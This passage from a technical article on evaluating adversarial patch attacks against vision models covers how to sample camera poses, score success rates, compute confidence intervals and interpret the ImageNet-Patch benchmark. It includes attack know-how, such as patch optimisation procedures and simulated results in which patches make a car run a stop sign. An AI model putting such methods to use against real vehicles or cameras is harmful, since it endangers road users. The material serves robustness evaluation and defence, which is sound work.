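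Detectors can also miss an object at close range, even without a patch. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) tried to make detectors see a red traffic light as green. They photographed a mobile traffic light from 2 to 10 metres, but the detectors recognised it reliably only from more than 6 metres, because up close it looked larger than the lights in the training data. A missed light below 6 metres is therefore weak evidence that a patch worked.

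To paste a patch into an image, the evaluator has to convert distances into pixels. In the camera formula of Lennon and colleagues, a patch of width L at distance D appears fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a 224-pixel image with a 60° field of view, f is about 194, so a patch one metre wide appears 48 pixels wide at 4 metres (22% of the image's side) and 19 pixels wide at 10 metres (9%). Success on ResNet-50 fell steeply when patches filled less than 30% of the side, which happens to this patch beyond 2.9 metres. A range based on measurements may therefore consist mostly of sizes at which patches do poorly, and a benchmark that tests only large patches would overstate the danger in such a deployment.

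### How often each distance occurs

Two evaluators can agree on the range and still get different scores. Suppose a camera views a patch from distances of 4 to 10 metres. The patch's apparent side is proportional to 1/distance, falling from 1 at 4 metres to 0.4 at 10 metres. The attack works only when the apparent side is above 0.7, so the camera must be closer than 4/0.7 = 5.71 metres.

With the same patch, model and range, the success rate still depends on how the evaluator samples the range. It is 1.71/6, or 28.6%, if distance is sampled uniformly, and 0.3/0.6, or 50%, if the apparent side is sampled uniformly between 0.4 and 1.

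For a camera approaching at constant speed, uniform distance is the right choice. The camera records frames at equal intervals of time, so it also records them at equal steps of distance. Other situations call for other distributions:

| Situation | Which distances are most common | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera approaches at constant speed | All equally common | 28.6% |
| Car brakes steadily from 10 metres and stops at 4 | Short ones | 53.5% |
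| Cameras stand evenly spread over open ground | Long ones | 19.8% |
| Evaluator samples apparent side uniformly | Short ones | 50.0% |

Sampling the apparent side uniformly happens to give a result close to the one for the braking car. It would still be a poor choice for an attack that hides a stop sign, because a car that doesn't detect the sign won't brake for it.

Wang and colleagues derive the distribution of sizes for constant speed. If a car starts at distance D₀ and drives at speed v while its camera records η frames per second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign's apparent size reaches s is

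$$F(s) = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{fL}{s}\right), \qquad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v\,s^2}$$

The derivative gives the number of frames at each size, so the probability of size s is proportional to 1/s². In the example, this again gives a success rate of (1/0.7 − 1)/(1/0.4 − 1) = 28.6%. Wang and colleagues also drove a simulated car towards a stop sign 30 times at 25 mph and found a similar distribution. Earlier attacks instead sampled size uniformly during optimisation.

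The difference is large when the range is wide. If sign sizes are sampled uniformly from 30 to 416 pixels, 82% of the samples are above 100 pixels, but during an approach at constant speed only 25% of frames show the sign that large. Uniform sampling would therefore optimise the patch mostly for the end of the approach.

This may help explain a result from the same paper. In simulation, Wang and colleagues optimised one patch for sizes of 30 to 100 pixels and another for 30 to 416 pixels, and tested both at distances of 4 to 35 metres. The first averaged a 70.5% success rate and the second 51.9%. The second patch succeeded 98.6% of the time between 4 and 5 metres, but no more than 6.1% of the time in any distance band from 5 to 20 metres. We would expect this pattern if they sampled sizes uniformly, as the earlier attacks did.

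The share of frames in which an attack works, even when measured correctly, does not show whether the attack causes harm. At 25 mph and 20 frames per second, the approach from 10 metres to 4 takes about 11 frames, and the attack in the example works in the last three. Under the tracking settings that Wang and colleagues took from Baidu's Apollo driving software, the tracker drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. If the car was already tracking the sign, three missed frames would not cause the tracker to drop it.

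### Parameters that change together

Sampling each parameter independently can produce poses that never occur. Suppose a sign faces the traffic and stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path. The viewing angle is 4° from frontal when the sign is 40 metres ahead, 17° at 10 metres and 31° at 5 metres. An evaluator who samples distances from 5 to 40 metres and yaw angles within 31° either way would sometimes test a 30° view at 40 metres, which would put the camera 23 metres to the side of the sign, probably off the road. Half of the samples would also angle the sign as if it stood on the other side of the path.

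The sign's position in the image also changes with distance. If the car drives straight and the camera points forward, the sign moves away from the centre of the image at the same rate as it grows. A sign 0.75 metres wide and 3 metres to the side always appears four sign widths from the centre of the image. Sampling position and size separately would break this relationship.

In 28 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, Yuan and Zhang found that patches on traffic signs had lopsided success curves. Moving the camera in one direction could turn the sign further away or push it towards the edge of the image, while moving it in the other direction did not. A range that is symmetric around the starting view would average the results from both directions, even though they are very different.

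The easiest way to keep such relationships is to sample a point on the camera's path and use it to calculate the distance, angle and position. An evaluator with recorded footage can also take whole poses from it. Wang and colleagues filmed from the driving lane, whereas earlier experimenters had moved straight towards the stop sign and rotated the sign to vary the angle.

### How little published ranges agree

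Recent papers differ widely in the ranges they use. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attacks traffic-sign classifiers with a thin patch around the edge of the sign. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacks robot models with patches optimised on the vision-language models that the robot models were built from. The table compares these with papers on other targets. Its middle columns describe optimisation, and a dash means the paper mentions no such setting.

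| Paper | Rotation | Size | Shear or shift | Poses per step | Test poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision Transformers* | ±20° | 25–125% of original | Shear ±0.7, random position | – | Random position, 30–60% of image |
| Ji, Hu and colleagues | ±15° | 90–110% of original | – | 4 | Photographs from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, at 0° and ±15° |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | ±10° in plane, ±5° out of plane | 2–3 times the light's width | Shift within a 10-pixel margin | – | Camera at 2–10 m and 1–7 m |
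| Yuan and Zhang | ±20° | 70–125% of original | Shift up to 12 pixels | 8 | 91 values of each of nine parameters |
| Liang and colleagues | ±20° | Fixed at half the shorter side of the person's box | – | – | Same size, new photographs |
| *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs* | ±30° | Fixed at 50 of 224 pixels | Shear ±0.2, random position | 8 | Random position |

None of the rotation ranges can be treated as a test range. Pavlitska and colleagues took theirs from an earlier paper and used it only for patches they meant to print. A benchmark that copied a row would test models on the conditions an attacker had prepared for, which may have little to do with any deployment.

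The same angle can also describe different transformations. Ji, Hu and colleagues use 15° in both optimisation and the printed test, but they rotate the image in its own plane in the first and move the camera to the side in the second. They also transform the whole patched image, so the patch and the sign always turn together. This suits a sticker fixed to a sign, but it would not make a patch robust to being stuck on crooked.

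They cropped the photographs from the printed test before classifying them, which removes much of the change in apparent size. The size range in their optimisation can therefore be narrower than the range of distances in the test, where the longest distance is three times the shortest. Their largest size is only 1.2 times the smallest. After cropping, distance mainly reduces detail. Success fell as the distance grew and stayed about the same across the three angles.

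The shear values are ambiguous because they have no unit. If shear is a slope, a value of 0.7 moves the top edge of a 128-pixel patch 90 pixels sideways relative to the bottom edge. PyTorch's affine functions take shear in degrees, and 0.7° would move the edge by less than two pixels. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the unit or by reporting where the patch's corners land at the ends of the range.

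The number of poses per step affects how noisy each update is, but not the range of transformations. Ji, Hu and colleagues chose four as a compromise, because computation rises in proportion to the number. Yuan and Zhang use eight poses per step for up to 5,000 steps, so one optimisation run can use up to 40,000 poses.

### Testing inside and outside the optimisation range

S(O, T) is the success rate of a patch that the attacker optimised over range O and the evaluator tested over range T. If the ranges are equal, S(T, T) estimates how vulnerable the model is to an attacker who knows the deployment. The evaluator should draw new test poses from the range, since reusing the optimisation poses could inflate the success rate of a patch that overfits them.

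A test range wider than the optimisation range, like the one Fendley and colleagues used, measures how far outside its optimisation range an existing patch remains dangerous. The overall success rate depends on how much wider the test range is. Suppose a patch optimised for rotations within 45° succeeds 90% of the time inside that range and 10% of the time outside it. Its success rate is 50% over rotations within 90° and 30% over the full circle. Reporting separate rates for inside and outside the optimisation range avoids this dependence.

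A shifted test range measures how well an attack works under conditions that the attacker did not expect, such as when a patch made for a nearby camera is viewed from far away. Sometimes the shift favours the attack. The patches in *Vision Transformers* were 32 to 160 pixels wide during optimisation. If the stated test sizes are fractions of the image's area, the patches were 123 to 174 pixels wide in the test, which left out most of the smaller sizes and included some larger than any used in optimisation.

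If a defence was trained on patched images, testing it only on poses from its training range can hide a weakness to other poses. The classifiers of Rao and colleagues, for example, had learned to resist patches at one fixed location but were weaker against patches elsewhere.

To claim that a model is robust over a range of transformations, an evaluator has to let the attacker optimise for that range. For example, an evaluator who tested only the upright-optimised patches of Lennon and colleagues over a full turn would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust, when the patches had not been optimised for rotation.

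Wang and colleagues made an attack far more successful by adapting it to the driving situation. In simulated tests against YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the original attack never made the car run the stop sign. The car ran the sign in 30% of tests when they sampled each size s with probability proportional to 1/s², and in 40% when they instead restricted the range to the distances that matter. With both changes, the car ran the sign in all ten tests.

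Making the optimisation range equal to the test range is a good start, but it may not give the strongest attack. In the comparison of sign sizes above, the patch optimised for the narrower range did better over the whole test. The evaluator should therefore try several optimisation ranges and distributions and report the most successful:

$$\text{vulnerability over } T \approx \max_{O}\; S(O, T)$$

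Researchers should choose O using photographs and poses that are not in the final test, so that the choice does not depend on chance results in that test. Yuan and Zhang found that very wide ranges were not consistently better than wide ones, so comparing a few candidates may be enough.

### Random, grid and stratified samples

After choosing the range and distribution, the evaluator needs a finite set of poses. Random sampling is the simplest method. It works with any number of parameters and preserves any dependence between them, and the evaluator can add more samples later. But it leaves gaps. If an evaluator draws 36 random angles from a full circle, about 13 of the circle's 36 ten-degree sectors will contain no samples.

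A grid has no such gaps and gives an easy-to-read curve, but the grid grows quickly with the number of parameters. Yuan and Zhang test 91 values of each of their nine parameters while holding the others near the starting view, and repeat each value with three variants of noise. That takes 2,457 images per scene. Combining just five values of every parameter would take almost two million images. Their method is feasible because it leaves out nearly all combinations, so it cannot show how two large changes interact.

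The result from a coarse grid also depends on where its points fall. In the distance example, a grid at 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres gives a success rate of 25%, and one at 5, 7 and 9 metres gives 33%. Attack strength can vary less smoothly with distance in physical tests than in this example. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports large spikes in some curves of attack strength against distance, so results at 4 and 6 metres may not reliably predict the result at 5 metres.

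Evenly spaced test values can line up with regular structure in the software or the model. Turning a square array of pixels by 90° only rearranges them, so testing only quarter turns misses the blur that interpolation causes at other angles. On a transformer with 16-pixel tokens, moving a patch in steps of 16 pixels never changes its alignment with the tokens, so a patch that depends on alignment could succeed at every tested position or at none.

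Stratified sampling avoids most of these problems. The evaluator divides the range into bands of equal probability and draws one random pose from each. In the distance example, 12 stratified samples come from bands half a metre wide. The attack always works in the first three bands and never in the last eight. Only the band from 5.5 to 6 metres is uncertain, so the estimate is either 25% or 33%. Its standard error is 4 percentage points. Purely random sampling gives a standard error of 13 points with 12 samples, and needs 120 samples to do as well.

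The advantage is smaller in a real test because results also vary between photographs, and stratifying the poses doesn't reduce that variation. But stratifying requires no extra testing. If the bands do not have equal probability, the evaluator has to weight them. The 71.2% average for the patched stop sign gives the one-metre band from 4 to 5 metres the same weight as each five-metre band. Weighting the bands by length, which is correct for constant speed, raises the average to 74.1%.

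When several parameters are stratified together, the number of band combinations multiplies with each added parameter, as in a grid. Latin hypercube sampling avoids this by stratifying each parameter separately and combining the bands at random. Twelve poses can then cover 12 bands of distance, 12 of roll and 12 of sideways offset, using each band once. This requires independent parameters, so for the roadside sign the evaluator should stratify the camera's position on the road and calculate the viewing angle from it.

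A reasonable plan is to use stratified samples for the main score and a grid to show how the score varies with any parameter of interest. Plain random sampling is suitable when there are many parameters and enough computing time for thousands of poses.

### Why models should share stored poses

If each model gets its own random poses, some models will get easier ones. Suppose a patch fools one model in 400 of 1,000 test cases and another in 360. With separate random cases, the difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be luck. If both models instead face the same cases and 340 of them fool both, the patch fools only the first model in 60 cases and only the second in 20. The standard error then falls to 0.9 points, so the same 4-point difference is good evidence that the models really differ.

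In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, the researchers compared patches in physical tests by showing each one on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, which kept position, size and orientation the same for every patch. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above or below, and included a blank screen and random noise as controls. In later tests with real people, the poses matched only roughly, and the researchers warn against directly comparing the scores of corresponding frames.

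Models can be tested on the same poses with different patches. Liang and colleagues tested each model with its own patch, using the same photographs for all of them. A patch made for one model may transfer badly to another, so testing them all with a common patch would partly measure how well that patch transfers.

The evaluator should store the poses as well as the random seed, in a table with one row per test case giving the photograph, position, angle and size. *Vision Transformers* fixes the seed at 2, which helps anyone who runs the same code. But the same seed would produce different poses with a different library version, or if the program drew an extra random number earlier.

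Positions and sizes in the table should be fractions of the image, so the same row works for every input size. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, for example, the vision-language models take 448-pixel images and the detectors take 640-pixel images.

Even with stored poses, different models can still be scored on different photographs. Liang and colleagues' grey-square control excludes different photographs for different models. Of 999 street photographs, it left 305 for the vision-language model InternVL3-2B and 366 for MiniCPM-V 4.6. The patches' success rates of 35.4% and 9.6% may therefore come from rather different photographs. Scoring both models only on the photographs left for both would make the comparison cleaner.

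Using a fixed set of poses to choose between patches or tune defences can inflate the results. An attacker might try 20 patches and keep the one with the best score. If every patch has a true success rate of 50% and their results on 100 test cases are independent, the best score will average about 59%. With 5,000 cases it would average about 51%, so a larger set reduces the problem. Defenders can overfit in the same way by adjusting a defence until it handles the published poses. An attacker who knows the poses can also optimise a patch for exactly those positions and angles.

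The evaluator can guard against this by using separate poses for optimisation, choosing between patches or defences, and the final test. A public benchmark can publish the distribution and one set of poses for development, and keep another set private. Its maintainers can periodically draw a new set from the same distribution and retest the leading models. If scores on the old and new poses differ by more than chance would explain, the old set has probably influenced the patches or the defences.

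## How to turn many poses into a score

After running a model on every stored pose, an evaluator has to reduce a long list of successes and failures to a few numbers. If a patch is tested at ten poses on each of 100 images, it might succeed in 400 of the 1,000 trials. It could do so by fooling the model at every pose on 40 images and at none on the other 60, or by fooling it at exactly four poses on every image. The average success rate is 40% in both cases, but the share of images on which the patch works in at least one pose is 40% in the first and 100% in the second.

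### Average, worst-case and quantile scores

Let q_i be the share of the tested poses at which the patch succeeds on image i. For N images, the three main scores are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[q_i > 0] \qquad \text{quantile}(\rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[q_i > \rho]$$

where the bracketed condition again counts as 1 or 0.

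Which score to use depends on who chooses the pose. If nobody does, the average estimates how often the patch will work, provided the test poses follow the same distribution as poses in deployment. mAST is such an average, also taken over target classes. The worst case is appropriate when an attacker can edit image files and try many poses on each one. The quantile score is the share of images on which the patch works at more than a fraction ρ of the poses, which is useful to someone who can tolerate rare failures but not frequent ones. In the example, with ρ = 0.5, this score is 40% in the first case and 0% in the second.

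If the attacker chooses a pose only once, such as the angle of a sticker, the evaluator needs a fourth score, the highest success rate over all images at any single pose. In the second case, this score is 100% if the patch works at the same four poses on every image, but 40% if the successes are spread evenly across the poses.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defined the quantile score for small perturbations of the whole image, arguing that a few rare perturbations can dominate a worst-case score. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the scores can differ. It tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise. Among images the model had classified correctly before noise was added, it stayed correct for 97.6% of noise samples on average, and for 89.8% of those images it stayed correct on at least 99% of the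 samples. Under the strongest attacks with perturbations of the same maximum size, its accuracy was 0%.

Plotting the quantile score against ρ also shows the other two scores. The curve's value at ρ = 0 is the worst case, and the area under the curve is the average. If two patches' curves cross, their ranking depends on which score is used. Kimhi and colleagues found that the curves for two 50-pixel patches on ResNet-50 cross at a ρ of about 0.4. At random positions, the "plate" patch succeeded on 39% of images and the "guitar" patch on 32%. When they counted an image as a success if any position worked, "plate" succeeded on 84% and "guitar" on 94%.

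### How much a search adds

The clearest comparison of random poses with a worst-case search comes from an experiment without patches. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, transformed whole ImageNet photographs, rotating them by up to 30° and shifting them by up to 24 of their 299 pixels in each direction. They measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50:

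| Choice of pose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 75.96% |
| One random pose | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random poses | 47.83% |
| Worst of 775 poses on a grid | 31.42% |

These numbers show how much the score depends on the search, though they do not predict how a patch would perform. One random pose lowers the model's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, while the grid lowers it by about 45. Gradient search got stuck at local peaks of the loss and found hardly more errors than a single random pose, so the worst-case accuracy it gives is twice the grid's.

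The result for ten poses also shows that errors cluster on certain images. If every image were equally likely to fail at each pose, the model would get all ten poses right on only about 1% of images (0.6339 to the tenth power). It got all ten right on 47.83%.

A change to the model can improve one score and barely affect the other. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training, accuracy rose to 68.60% at a random pose but only to 32.90% on the grid. Training on the worst of ten random poses raised these scores to 73.19% and 52.76%.

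The gap is smaller in some newer models, at least for shifts alone. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT-Small, a transformer with 82.0% accuracy on ImageNet. A random shift left 91.4% of its predictions unchanged, but its accuracy fell to 70.9% at the worst shift on a grid. A version they redesigned to respond consistently to shifts had 81.8% accuracy without a shift and 81.3% at the worst one.

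A worst-case score is hard to interpret without the number of poses searched, since searching 775 poses instead of 10 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by another 16 points. One way to check a search is to repeat part of it on a finer grid. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that accuracy was only slightly lower on a grid of 7,500 transformations than on a coarser one. Other models may need small steps between poses, because *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed the model's representation of it for about 40% of test images.

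Testing a patch at many positions can make even a tiny one look dangerous. In the tests by Kimhi and colleagues, a 10-pixel "plate" patch, which covers 0.2% of the image, changed the label in at least one position on 69% of images. With positions two pixels apart, there are about 11,700 possible positions for this patch, compared with about 7,700 for the 50-pixel patch. Without an equally thorough search using a control patch, it is unclear how much of the 69% comes from the pattern.

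### Which images to count

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong without a patch and 500 wrong with one, and that all 200 earlier errors persist. The evaluator could report any of these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate over all images | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Success rate over images the model first got right | 300 / 800 | 37.5% |
| Attack gain | 50% − 20% | 30 points |

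The 50% is the model's error rate when the patch is present, whatever the reason for the errors. The 37.5% is how often the patch turns a correct answer into an error. Yuan and Zhang use attack gain, which is the increase in the error rate over all images.

The last two measures differ in how they treat errors that the patch happens to correct. If the patch corrected 20 of the earlier errors and caused 320 new ones, the total would still be 500 and the gain 30 points, but the success rate would rise to 40%. *REAP* reports similar results. Its Faster R-CNN detector missed 20.2% of traffic signs without a patch and 50.5% with a small one, a gain of 30.3 points. Among signs detected without the patch, the success rate was 39.2%. That rate would have been about 38.0% if every earlier miss had persisted, so the patch may have made a few missed signs detectable. The comparison is approximate because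 the published rates are averages over types of sign.

For a pasted patch, one run on the original photograph gives the baseline for every pose. When the camera moves, each view needs its own baseline, because the model may fail at a difficult view even without a patch. Attack gain still includes errors caused by covering part of the image, so it does not replace the control patch.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In noise tests by Zhang and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 stayed correct under at least 99% of the noise samples for 98.0% of the images it had first classified correctly, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model. But the adversarially trained model classified only 83.8% of the clean images correctly, and the ordinary one 94.9%. As shares of all images, the scores are about 82% and 85%, so the ordinary model ranks higher. Either denominator is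 legitimate, but scores with different denominators can't be meaningfully compared. Zhang and colleagues excluded images that the model had misclassified before any noise was added, and they suspect that the code released by Robey and colleagues included them.

### Confidence intervals

If the trials are independent, the standard 95% confidence interval for a success rate p over n trials is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

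For 400 successes in 1,000 trials, this gives 40% ± 3.0 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error (the square root in this formula) and the number of test items next to every score.

The formula fails with few trials or with rates close to 0 or 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model tests, advises against it below a few hundred items. Wilson's interval is a better choice:

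$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For the patch that succeeded on 15 of 16 images in Brown and colleagues' saved output, the standard formula gives a confidence interval of 82% to 106%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. Wilson's formula gives 72% to 99%. After 50 failures and no successes, the standard interval has zero width, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 7%.

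### Trials that share an image or a patch

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent. But poses of the same image share its object, background and lighting, so a patch that works at one pose is more likely to work at another. In the first case of the opening example, the ten trials on each image always agree, so the test has only 100 independent results. The standard error is 4.9 points, not the 1.5 that the formula gives for 1,000 trials.

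To correct for this, the evaluator can compute q_i for each image and treat these N values as the data. The standard error of the average is then the standard deviation of the N values divided by √N. Miller applied an equivalent correction to reading tests with several questions about the same passage, and one standard error became about three times as large.

Results on images that share a patch are also related, because optimising the patch again from a different random start gives a different pattern, which may be stronger or weaker on all images at once. Whether this matters depends on the claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that adjusting for clustering is appropriate when the groups in the data are a sample from a larger population of groups. For a claim about one particular printed patch, only the images are a sample, but for a claim about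 a method of making patches, or about a model's vulnerability to that method, the patches are a sample too.

When every patch appears on every image, the evaluator can account for both with the method in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). The results form a table with one row per image and one column per patch, and each cell holds all the poses for that pair:

1. Draw as many images as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
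2. Draw the patches in the same way, independently of the images.
3. Keep the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet, and compute the score from them. If an image appears twice and a patch three times, their cell counts six times.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling single trials instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. The pigeonhole bootstrap is not exact either, because no resampling method gives the correct variance for two crossed factors, according to *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018). Its error usually makes the interval too wide. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that the estimated variance can be about three times too high when the results depend only on particular combinations of row and column. With only three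 or four patches, any bootstrap gives little information about patches in general, so it is better to report each patch's score.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator tests P independently optimised patches on the same N images, with K random poses for each pair. If no patch does unusually well or badly on particular images, the variance of the average score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{patch}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pose}}}{PNK}$$

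The three σ² terms describe how much success varies between patches, between images and between poses. They have to come from a small pilot test. As an illustration, let them be 0.01, 0.09 and 0.14, which add up to the total variance for a success rate of 40%. A budget of 10,000 model runs then gives these standard errors:

| Patches | Images | Poses per pair | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.4 points |
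| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 50 | 200 | 1 | 2.6 points |

With a single patch, adding images or poses cannot bring the standard error below 10 points. If the claim is only about that patch, the first term disappears, and the standard errors in the first two rows fall to 3.0 and 0.5 points.

The table leaves out the computation needed to make the patches. Lennon and colleagues optimised each patch on 6,400 images, with a forward and a backward pass for every image. Using 50 patches instead of ten would therefore raise the number of optimisation images from 64,000 to 320,000, but reduce the standard error by only 0.7 points. Ten patches on 1,000 images would be a sensible choice here.

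Extra images reduce the variance of an average score more than extra poses do. In Miller's example, the success rates of individual items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each item is an image tested in several poses, using two poses instead of one reduces the variance by a third and using four halves it, but no number of poses can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of images halves the variance and requires the same number of tests as adding a second pose. Extra poses are mainly useful when suitable photographs are scarce.

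Worst-case and quantile scores need many poses per image. If a patch works on an image at 1% of poses, ten random poses have about a 10% chance of including one that works, and it takes about 300 poses to raise that chance to 95%. An evaluator who also wants an average score can use most of the budget for many images with one pose each, and the rest for a few hundred images with several hundred poses each.

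### What to report

An average success rate should come with a curve showing how success varies with each important pose parameter. In a physical test by Yuan and Zhang, a printed patch succeeded in 45.3% of photographs overall, but from less than a metre away, its success rate fell from 62.6% within 15° of frontal to 0.2% beyond 45°. Each point on the curve needs its own confidence interval. The sweeps by Lennon and colleagues used 320 images per pose. With that many images, a 50% success rate for one patch has a confidence interval of about 5.5 percentage points either way, so small bumps in a curve may be due to chance.

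Targeted attacks also need a result for each target class, since success varies widely between classes. With only one patch per class, an easy class looks the same as a lucky optimisation run. Making three or more patches for a few of the classes would help to tell them apart.

The control patch should appear in the same tables and curves as the adversarial patch, with the same denominator. For a worst-case score, the evaluator should state whether the search used a grid, random sampling or gradients, how many poses it tried for each patch, and the range and spacing of those poses. If the evaluator publishes the result of every trial, with its image, patch and pose, readers can compute whichever score fits their deployment.

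## ImageNet-Patch as a worked example

Optimising new patches for every model takes a lot of computation, and badly chosen settings produce weak patches that make a model look robust. *ImageNet-Patch* provides ten ready-made patches to paste onto standard photographs. Pintor and colleagues published the journal version in 2023, with results for 127 ImageNet classifiers. Most of the choices discussed so far, such as the range of poses, the patch size and the denominator, affect how to interpret its scores.

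### Making the patches

Each patch has its own target class: soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock or cellular phone. Pintor and colleagues optimised every patch on three convolutional networks at once: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. A pattern that fools several models is more likely to *transfer*, which means that it also fools models the attacker did not use. The objective is expectation over transformation with an extra sum over the models:

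$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim T}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20} L\big(x_j \oplus A\delta,\; y_t;\; \theta_m\big)\right]$$

Here δ is the patch, A is a random pose, x_j is one of 20 photographs, ⊕ pastes the patch into it, y_t is the target class and θ_m stands for the weights of model m. The loss L is the cross-entropy, which falls as the target class becomes more probable. The procedure for one patch is:

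1. Fill a square of 50 by 50 pixels with random values.
2. For each of the 20 photographs, draw a rotation within 22.5° either way and a shift of up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis, and paste the patch there.
3. Run the patched photographs through all three models and average the 60 resulting gradients.
4. Change the patch's pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, with a learning rate of 1.
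5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the patch has had 5,000 updates.

The 20 photographs come from 20 different classes, and none shows the target class, because the "banana" patch could score well on a picture of a banana without changing the prediction. The full optimisation run uses 100,000 poses but only 20 photographs, whereas Lennon and colleagues used 6,400 images per patch. The patches still worked on new photographs, although optimising on more photographs might have made them stronger.

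The patch stays 50 pixels wide throughout. Leaving out scaling is odd, because the paper's own example of why a patch must tolerate transformations is a car approaching a traffic sign, and the sign appears larger as the car gets closer.

Pintor and colleagues pasted each patch at a random pose into 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, which gave 50,000 test cases. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, uses the same photographs, so researchers can compare a model's patch score with its scores against other attacks.

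### Results with pasted patches

The benchmark's three main scores are clean accuracy (accuracy on unpatched photographs), robust accuracy and the targeted success rate. All three are top-1 rates, meaning they are based only on the class the model ranks first. They are calculated over every photograph, including those the model gets wrong without a patch.

The table shows seven of the 15 classifiers that Pintor and colleagues report in detail. The last column is 100% minus the sum of robust accuracy and targeted success.

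| Classifier | Used in optimisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Targeted success | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 29.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 28.0% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 63.1% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 44.1% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training (Salman et al.) | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 51.1% |
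| Best model trained on extra data | No | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% | 21.8% |

On SqueezeNet, the patches changed most predictions to the target class. On MobileNet, they raised the error rate by 19.6 percentage points, but the model predicted the target class in only 1.7% of cases, so nearly all the extra errors were other wrong classes. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, they raised the error rate by 15.5 points, and targeted success was close to the rate expected without a patch, which averages about 0.1% per class with 1,000 classes.

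A patch can make the target class more probable without making it the model's top prediction. GoogLeNet ranked the target class among its ten most probable classes in 48.2% of cases, compared with 14.1% for MobileNet and 3.4% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The 9.0% top-1 success rate therefore understates the patches' effect on GoogLeNet.

The choice of score also changes the ranking. MobileNet has higher robust accuracy than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, 54.1% to 48.6%, but it loses more accuracy to the patches and predicts the target class more often. A leaderboard sorted by robust accuracy would rank MobileNet higher partly because it classifies ordinary photographs better.

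### What the random patches add

Pintor and colleagues also tested models with random patches and found that accuracy under them was close to a linear function of clean accuracy. *ImageNet Patch First Revision*, a July 2022 manuscript of the same paper, reports correlations with clean accuracy of 0.99 for random patches and 0.85 for adversarial ones. Clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 98% of the variation between models under random patches and about 72% under adversarial patches. An evaluator would learn little from random patches beyond what clean accuracy already shows, while adversarial patches reveal further differences between models.

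A correlation does not show how much random patches lower accuracy. If a random square lowered every model's accuracy by 15 points, the correlation would still be perfect. An evaluator needs the ResNet-50's accuracy under random patches to find out how much of its 15.5-point drop comes from the pattern, but the paper shows such results only in a plot.

The control may also cover fewer models than the main test. The p-value printed beside the 0.99 correlation is about 4 in 10 million, which is far too large for 127 models but would fit about nine. Some other p-values in the manuscript do not match their correlations either, so this mismatch is only weak evidence of a smaller sample, but it is a reason to rerun the control before relying on it.

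### The printed test

Pintor and colleagues printed the ten patches and photographed each one on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, in three poses per object. This gave 90 photographs, which they ran through the same 15 classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with printed patches | Targeted success, printed | Targeted success, pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 45.6% | 22.2% | 34.4% | 61.0% |
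| MobileNet | 78.9% | 34.4% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | 72.2% | 13.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
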